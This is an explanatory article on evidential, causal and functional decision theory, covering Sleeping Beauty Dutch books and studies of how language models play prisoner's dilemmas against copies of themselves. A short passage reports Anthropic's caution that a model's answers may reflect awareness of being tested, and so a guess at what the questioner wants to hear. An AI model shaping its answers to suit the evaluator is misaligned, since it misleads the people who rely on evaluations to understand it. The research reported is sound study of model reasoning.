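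Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red in any later round. If he does this in the second round, he loses the dollar and changes nothing. The captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

If John doesn't pay, his credence that he faces torture is 0.9. If he pays, there are two possible sequences. The lights may be red both times, in which case the second is meaningless and the probability of torture is 0.9. Or they may be green and then red, in which case the two signals cancel out and the probability is 0.5. As long as John isn't certain that this is the first round, his credence in torture if he pays is between 0.5 and 0.9. EDT recommends paying if he cares enough about avoiding torture.

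To see where the good news comes from, suppose that 1,000 people who never pay and 1,000 people who always pay go through this, and that the coin lands tails for half of each group. The expected numbers are as follows:

| | Never pay | Always pay |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights seen by people who face torture | 900 | 945 |
| Red lights seen by people who will go free | 100 | 145 |
| Share of red lights that precede torture | 90% | 86.7% |
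| People who face torture | 500 | 500 |

The payers spend $1,090 on 90 extra red lights. The extra lights make each red light less alarming, but the captors torture just as many payers. If John uses 86.7% as his credence given that he pays, EDT recommends paying as long as avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him, even if he has to pay twice.

CDT recommends keeping the dollar, because John can't change how the coin landed. FDT agrees, because his decision procedure doesn't affect the coin either.

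Isaacs and Levinstein also use the case to turn the argument from riches against EDT. People who don't pay end up richer than people who do and are no more likely to face torture, and everyone can see this in advance. EDT's followers also ended up poorer in Weatherson's announcement game, but that result depended on a demon's guesses and on the size of the payoffs after heads.

The tickle defence doesn't apply here, because the relevant evidence is John's choice, whatever he feels beforehand. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's advice, but they are sceptical of such requirements, partly because these sometimes rule out every option.

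### Not knowing which round it is

Some philosophers think John's memory loss is a failure of rationality. For them, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest a version in which John has a twin instead of a second round, and both twins are sure they will make the same choice. The correlation is then between two people, as in the dilemma against a copy, and nobody forgets anything.

A more serious difficulty concerns *self-locating* beliefs, which are beliefs about one's own place in the world, such as which round it is now. According to the "Relevance-Limiting Thesis", only evidence about the world as a whole should change one's credence in facts about the world as a whole, such as how the coin landed. On this view, John learns from seeing red only that he sees red at least once.

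Paying can't affect whether this happens, since John gets the chance to pay only after seeing red. Out of 1,000 people, an expected 590 see at least one red light, and 495 of these face torture. Both numbers are the same for payers and non-payers. John's credence in torture is therefore about 0.84 whether or not he pays, so under EDT he should keep his dollar.

Most philosophers who work on the subject reject the thesis, but Isaacs and Levinstein also change the case so that the thesis no longer matters. A second coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse, so John can't have exactly the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, he can rule out the worlds in which no dim red light ever flashes. Even according to the thesis, his credence in torture is then 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does.

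### Ostriches and pills

Lewis also said that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". One could accept this description but deny that it is a criticism. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed acknowledges that EDT recommends options that signal good news without causing it, and options that "scramble their own signals of bad news". He thinks both recommendations are defensible.

Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed answers Lewis by distinguishing several senses in which a theory can resemble an ostrich. Some apply to every standard decision theory, and others don't apply even to EDT. Ahmed prefers to use the label only for theories that would have people manipulate their own beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes them think everything is fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because someone deciding whether to take it uses their present beliefs, and according to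 those beliefs the pill doesn't make good outcomes more likely, even if they would feel more cheerful afterwards.

John's dollar is different because his *present* credence in torture is lower on the supposition that he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed about the pill, but they think EDT's advice to John is a mistake, whether or not we use the word "ostrich" for it.

They compare it to paying for false alarms. Suppose a company can predict your migraines and warns you the day before each one. For an extra fee, it will also send false warnings at random, so that each warning is less worrying. EDT doesn't recommend buying this service, since you would have just as many migraines. But once a warning arrives, it would be good news to learn that you had already bought the service. John is deciding whether to pay and has also just received a warning. By paying now, he gets evidence that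 he may already have paid, in which case the red light is not evidence of anything.

Avoiding information can make more sense when, unlike in John's case, a later decision depends on it. In a version of Newcomb's problem, the experimenters will tell the agent what is in the opaque box before it chooses, unless it pays them $1. A follower of EDT who knows the contents takes both boxes, and the predictor foresees this, so EDT recommends paying to stay ignorant. The agent would rather commit itself to one-boxing, but it can't, and paying $1 is a cheap substitute.

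### Sleeping Beauty and double counting

In John's case, EDT recommends paying for better news about one coin. It can also recommend a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money however the coins land. The explanation starts with the best-known puzzle about self-locating belief.

Experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. "Halfers" think that when she wakes, her credence in heads should still be 1/2. "Thirders" think it should be 1/3, because in a long series of such experiments a third of awakenings would follow heads.

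*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) gives an example in which she chooses Left or Right each time she wakes. Left pays 5 after heads and nothing after tails, while Right pays 2 after tails and nothing after heads. Before the experiment, always choosing Left has an expected value of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and always choosing Right has an expected value of 0.5 × (2 + 2) = 2, so Left is the better plan.

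A thirder who follows EDT disagrees once she is awake. She expects to make the same choice on both days after tails, so she values Right at 2/3 × 4 ≈ 2.67 and Left at 1/3 × 5 ≈ 1.67. She has counted the extra awakening twice, because it both raised her credence in tails from 1/2 to 2/3 and doubled the amount she expects to win after tails.

Counting Beauty's second waking only once, either in the probabilities or in the winnings, would give the right answer. A halfer who follows EDT values Left at 2.5 and Right at 2. A thirder who follows CDT ignores the other day's winnings, and values Left at 1.67 and Right at 1.33. Briggs proved in 2010 that neither combination can be Dutch-booked, provided that Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes.

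### Bets in white, black and grey rooms

Halfers who follow EDT lose this protection if the awakenings differ in an irrelevant way. In Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015), the experimenters always wake Beauty twice and toss two coins to choose the colour of her room. The first coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. The second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

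| | Probability | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | 1/4 | White | Grey |
| White, opposite | 1/4 | White | Black |
| Black, opposite | 1/4 | Black | White |
| Black, grey | 1/4 | Black | Grey |

A bookmaker offers Beauty two kinds of bet. The first is available once, before the experiment. It costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey". The other is available each time she wakes in a white or black room. It costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin lands "opposite".

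The first bet has an expected payout of 21, so followers of both EDT and CDT accept it. If Beauty wakes in a white room, three of the four possibilities are left, all equally likely, and in two of them the second coin landed "opposite". A follower of CDT therefore calculates the second bet's expected payout as 2/3 × 33 = 22, which is less than the price, and refuses it.

A follower of EDT also considers what she does in a black room. The bets treat white and black alike, so accepting now is strong evidence that she also accepts there. If the second coin landed "opposite", she therefore expects to win twice, gaining 2 × 9 = 18. If it landed "grey", she loses 24 once. The expected gain is

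2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4,

so she accepts, and does the same in a black room. Her total result is then certain:

- If the second coin lands "grey", she gains 22 on the first bet and loses 24 on the second, for a net loss of 2.
- If it lands "opposite", she loses 20 on the first bet and gains 9 on each of the other two, for a net loss of 2.

Each bet pays off in some state, so none is dominated by refusing it. But accepting all of them is strictly dominated by accepting none. Before the experiment, a policy of taking the second bet is worth 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3. Beauty reaches +4 instead because seeing a white room rules out "black, grey", the only possibility in which she would bet in a black room and lose.

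Conitzer finds it implausible to deny that a choice in a white room is evidence about a choice in a black one. If we see Kim being kind to someone standing on Kim's left, we don't conclude that Kim is kind only to people on that side. EDT recommends the second bet even if the correlation is imperfect, as long as accepting the bet in one room raises the probability of accepting it in the other by more than 1/3.

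The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything that Beauty doesn't. Someone who slept and forgot along with her could offer her all the same bets. Beauty can lose even if she knows the whole scheme in advance.

### Two people with one account

In another version, the two awakenings happen to different people, White and Black, who share a bank account and both want to maximise its balance. The experimenters wake both with probability 1/2, only White with probability 1/4, and only Black with probability 1/4. The second bet now pays if both are awake, and each person can buy half of the first bet beforehand. They can't communicate, but they reason alike.

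If White wakes, she thinks there is a 2/3 probability that Black is awake too. She expects Black to choose as she does, so she values the bet at +4, just as Beauty did. Black reasons the same way, and the account loses 2 whatever happens, even though nobody has forgotten anything. The mistake is easier to see here because each counts in favour of accepting the whole 18 that they gain together when both are awake.

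Copies can make the same mistake in larger numbers. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses Paul Christiano's calculator case, in which a mathematical statement is initially 50% likely to be true, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time outputs "true". Suppose a bet wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. A single person should refuse the bet, since the expected loss is about $9.

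Now suppose that 100 copies each have their own calculator and care only about their combined winnings. If the statement is true, about 99 of them see "true"; if it is false, about one does. Under EDT, a copy that sees "true" expects a total gain of 0.99 × 99 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about $88, if it accepts. Before anyone looks at a calculator, though, the policy of accepting after seeing "true" has an expected value of 0.5 × 99 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −$450.50. The two values differ so much because the copy's calculation uses the calculator's reliability twice, first to raise its credence in the statement and then to raise the number of copies it expects to win with it.

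### Which rule for beliefs avoids the loss

In the coloured rooms, a follower of EDT refuses the second bet if her credence in "grey" is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Four rules for self-locating belief give these results:

| Rule for updating on an awakening | Heads, original puzzle | "Grey", in a white room |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each world by its number of awakenings with this evidence | 1/3 | 1/3 |
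| Weight each world by the share of its awakenings that have this evidence | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Only rule out worlds with no such awakening | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| As in the second rule, but count only awakenings with a bet | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first rule is the "self-indication assumption". The others are versions of the "self-sampling assumption" and differ in which awakenings they compare with the present one (the "reference class"). The third rule protects followers of EDT in the original puzzle and gives the same answer as the Relevance-Limiting Thesis in Torture. It fails both in the coloured rooms and when John's lights differ in brightness, because each experience then occurs at most once in any world.

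Only the fourth rule avoids the loss. Under that rule, Beauty would value the second bet at 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3, the same as before the experiment. But Conitzer doubts that anyone could justify leaving out the grey rooms without mentioning the bets, and it is hard to accept that beliefs about a coin should depend on which bets are offered.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* similarly objects to choosing a rule for beliefs by its betting results. An agent double counts only if it follows EDT and cares about the winnings of its other selves or copies. It would be strange for someone's credence in heads to depend on how altruistic they were, or on their view of Newcomb's problem.

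It defends EDT by arguing that a loss Beauty can foresee with certainty on Sunday doesn't show that her later choice is wrong. If she can commit herself on Sunday, then under EDT she should rule out the second bet. If she can't, she later wakes with new evidence and has no reason to decide as though she still lacked it. This is also the best defence of paying after the termite letter arrives. The defence is consistent, but it implies that followers of EDT would often pay to stop themselves from following EDT later.

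An agent could also keep evaluating whole policies by its original probabilities. It would then refuse the second bet and ignore the predictor's letter, whichever of these rules it used for its beliefs.

### Why the same reasoning pays against a copy

Policies chosen in advance sometimes agree with EDT. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, both favour cooperating, because the other player's payment depends on what the shared decision procedure produces.

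The same thing can happen to a single person with memory loss. In Conitzer's "Three Awakenings", Beauty always wakes three times, presses Left or Right each time, and receives a sum that depends on how often she presses Right:

| Times she presses Right | Payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | $200 |
| 1 | $300 |
| 2 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 |

Suppose she is sure that her other two choices match. If both are Left, pressing Right now brings her $300 instead of $200. If both are Right, it brings her $100 instead of nothing. CDT therefore recommends Right every time, and she ends up with $100, whereas she ends up with $200 if she follows EDT, which recommends Left every time. There is no coin and no evidence to update on, so her other choices enter the calculation only once.

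The termite letter and John's lights involve no such benefit. Payers have termites as often as refusers do in the first case, and face torture as often in the second, so their policy is correlated only with who gets the letter or how often the light is red. In the coloured rooms, the correlated choice has a real payoff, and EDT's error is to give it too much weight. Counted once, two gains of 9 don't make up for an equally likely loss of 24, but Beauty thinks "opposite" is twice as likely as "grey", which makes the bet look good.

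Conitzer also considers whether two Beauties could each be rational and still lose money together, as causal decision theorists say of two players who both defect. Those players have conflicting interests, since each would like to be the only one to defect. White and Black both want as much money as possible in the same account, so conflicting interests cannot explain their loss.

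## Language models playing copies of themselves

People never meet exact copies of themselves, but a company can run thousands of instances of the same language model. The instances share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so two instances given the same prompt have the same probability of giving any particular answer. Their answers can still differ because models usually choose their words partly at random.

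In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* described an experiment in which researchers trained Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 on one-shot games against other instances of itself. Kimi learned to defect and became more likely to say that causal decision theory (CDT) is correct.

### The games

In the basic game, Kimi's payoffs were as follows:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
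|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

These are the payoffs of the standard prisoner's dilemma with 1 subtracted from each, so EDT again recommends cooperating only if p − r exceeds 1/2. Here p is the probability that the copy cooperates given that Kimi cooperates, and r is the probability that the copy cooperates given that Kimi defects.

Because the two instances choose their words separately, Kimi's choice is evidence about its copy's choice only if Kimi is unsure how likely it is to cooperate. If it knows that it either always cooperates or always defects, but not which, p − r is 1 and EDT recommends cooperating. If it knows its exact probability of cooperating, p − r is 0 and EDT recommends defecting. If it considers every probability equally likely, p − r is 1/3 and EDT still recommends defecting. A model that defects in this game may therefore be following either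 theory.

The researchers wrote 32 prompts, none of which contains words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory". In one, two stallholders at a market each decide whether to hold their prices or slash them. In another, each instance writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. Four prompts state that the instance's choice has no direct effect on the other's and that the two may differ.

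Half of the prompts offer 10 points instead of 2 for defecting against a cooperator. A model that cooperates with probability m, independently of its copy, expects m points in the basic game and 9m − 8m² in the 10-point game. Its expected score is highest in the basic game when it always cooperates, and in the 10-point game when m is 9/16, where it expects about 2.5 points. Even someone choosing one policy for every instance would therefore want Kimi to defect almost half the time in the 10-point game.

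### Why the training favours defection

Reinforcement learning (the "RL" of the title) scores a model's answers and trains the model to make higher-scoring ones more likely. Kimi answered each prompt 16 times in each of 70 training steps, for a total of 35,840 answers. Each answer's score was its average payoff against the other 15 answers to the same prompt. Training made an answer more likely if it scored above the 16 answers' average, and less likely if it scored below.

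Suppose that k of the 16 answers cooperate in the basic game. Each cooperator faces k − 1 other cooperators and 16 − k defectors, so it scores

[(k − 1) − (16 − k)]/15 = (2k − 17)/15.

Each defector gets 2 from each of the k cooperators and nothing from the other defectors, so it scores 2k/15. Defectors therefore lead by 17/15, whatever k is.

| Cooperators in the group | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average |
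|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The group average is k/16, which falls from 1 when everyone cooperates to 0 when everyone defects. However, no answer gets credit for belonging to a cooperative group.

If one answer switched from cooperating to defecting while the other 15 stayed the same, its score would rise by 1, the dominance gain. The remaining 2/15 of the lead arises because each defector faces one more cooperator than each cooperator in its group does. The training therefore compares actions while holding the other players' choices fixed, as dominance reasoning does, and leaves out the news term.

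With the 10-point payoff, the defectors' lead is (8k + 17)/15, so it grows with the number of cooperators, k. In the constructed game, where defecting only weakly dominates, the lead would be (k + 2)/15. It would fall from 17/15 with 15 cooperators to 3/15 with one, so the pressure to defect would weaken as cooperation became rare.

One commenter thought the fall in average reward showed that the training algorithm had failed. The reply was that the trained model would do better than the original against any fixed opponent, even though it does worse against itself. Similarly, a chess program that improves by playing itself may win a smaller share of its games, because its opponent improves too.

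Whether reinforcement learning favours defection depends on what it rewards and compares. Rewarding each instance with the total payoff of both players would favour cooperation, because mutual cooperation would earn 2, defection by one player 1, and mutual defection 0. Cooperation could also spread if the training compared whole models, each playing against its own copies, because a model that always cooperates scores 1 against itself in the basic game.

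### What changed in Kimi's answers

The researchers published Kimi's reasoning about the market stalls at three points in training. At the first step, Kimi reasoned that the other vendor would reach the same conclusion, and held its price. It did the same at step 35. At step 70, it slashed its price because slashing was strictly dominant. It still noted that the other vendor was an identical instance, but concluded that both would recognise the dominant option and slash.

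The scoring made this change in behaviour predictable. More surprisingly, Kimi's views on decision theory changed as well. The researchers asked it 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and it chose CDT 3.4 times as often as before the training. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, it answered "yes" 18 times out of 20, up from 0 out of 20.

But a small change in wording could remove the effect. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where one-boxing is popular, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, Kimi answered "no" all 20 times, both before and after the training. It often ended its reasoning by agreeing with the forum that cooperating is rational. Because Kimi gave both sets of answers, it is hard to attribute one settled view to it.

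When Kimi didn't choose CDT, it mostly favoured FDT or related theories over EDT. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100.

The researchers emphasise that their setting was very simple and designed to produce the effect cheaply. They don't expect companies to train their models on games so similar to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Other multi-agent training could have a similar effect, but the pressure towards CDT might be much weaker and noisier. Companies might also use far more such training. Or they might easily reverse its effect by training models towards a different decision theory. Nobody has a good estimate of how large the effect is in ordinary training.

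### A benchmark for decision theory

The researchers also tested Kimi on DTBench, which Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, DTBench contains 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decisions are informative about the behaviour of similar agents. Of these, 407 test "capability" and have correct answers. One might ask, for example, what CDT recommends in a particular case. Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right. The other 130 test "attitudes", such as whether the model would take one box or two.

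After the training, 24 of Kimi's answers on attitudes had changed from ones that only EDT supports to ones that only CDT supports, and 2 had changed the other way. On balance, about 32% of its EDT-only answers switched. Only 3 of the 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, 7 involved a predictor, and 3 were abstract, so the change wasn't limited to games like those in the training. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, so it hadn't simply forgotten what each theory recommends.

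The main finding in 2024 was that models with higher capability scores also tended to favour EDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports the same pattern among newer models. Capability scores and agreement with EDT also rise when a model spends more computation on its answer. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was answering 98% of the capability questions correctly by August 2026.

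This trend seems to conflict with the Kimi result, since models have become more capable partly through reinforcement learning. A commenter who helped develop DTBench suggested that AI companies may not yet be doing much training that would push models towards CDT.

### EDT or FDT?

The trend towards EDT may instead be a trend towards FDT. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a discussion of another Anthropic model, one of the benchmark's developers says that EDT and FDT almost always agree on its questions. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 denies endorsing EDT.

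Anthropic examined 102 cases in which Mythos 5 explicitly considered FDT or a related theory. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT and disagreed with CDT, and it always chose the answer that FDT and EDT favour. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose their answer 10 times.

In one of those cases, the stock-market version of XOR blackmail, the model refused to pay. It also recognised the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and wrote that the expected answer was "No". Anthropic accepts that such choices may partly reflect the model's awareness that it is being tested. If so, a model's stated attitude may be a guess about what the questioner wants to hear.

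The Smoking Lesion could in principle help separate the theories, but DTBench contains few questions like it and doesn't assume that EDT recommends abstaining, because defenders of EDT dispute this. Cooper found one such question on which Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, even though both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence favour smoking. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* tested models in early 2026 and found that they one-box, smoke and take the thirder position on Sleeping Beauty. One-boxing and smoking together fit FDT, but they also fit EDT if the tickle defence works.

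Some of the attitude questions measure more than a preference between CDT and EDT. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will learn to behave more like a follower of CDT than of EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. "No" counts as the CDT answer, but someone could give it without favouring CDT.

### How models play

A model that endorses one-boxing may not cooperate with its copy. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, from June 2025, reports pilot results suggesting that cooperating with a twin was less popular among models than one-boxing, even though the two problems are similar. It also warns that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons.

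*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Some prompts included a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was to the model. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

Six of the models, including Kimi K2.6, always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. The other three were less consistent:

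- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, even 100%.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher scores.
- GPT-4o chose largely at random, and cooperated only slightly more often as the score rose.

Models that defected at 100% tended to treat the other player as a separate agent beyond their control, as CDT does. Others used the score as the probability that the other player would choose as they did. Most of these assumed that it would otherwise defect, but a few assumed that it would otherwise do the opposite of what they did. With the payoffs of Kimi's basic game, cooperating is better when the score is above 50% under the first assumption and above 75% under the second.

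Kundu and colleagues also propose an equilibrium concept for such players. A player considering a switch to another strategy expects the other to make the same switch with probability b and otherwise stay put. The players are in equilibrium if neither expects to gain by switching. When b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, and when b is 1, each player chooses as though also choosing for an exact copy.

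In Kimi's basic game, a player who considers switching from mutual defection to cooperation expects b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1, which is more than the 0 from defecting only if b is above 1/2. In the constructed game, where a player loses nothing by cooperating against a defector, the same switch yields 2b, so mutual defection is not an equilibrium for any b above zero.

The models' written reasoning often fits this kind of calculation. Arguments resembling Hofstadter's superrationality became more common as the similarity score rose and appeared in up to 96% of answers. The models usually mentioned their own payoffs and rarely mentioned the players' combined payoff, so they don't seem to have cooperated out of concern for the other player.

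Some of the cooperation had little to do with real similarity. Three models, from Google, xAI and Alibaba, sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but gave no number. Google's and Anthropic's models responded to scores that were only random noise, which give no evidence about what the other player will do. When models judged similarity by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated that model as very similar to themselves. If they overestimate the similarity, EDT may lead them to cooperate with players who are likely to defect.
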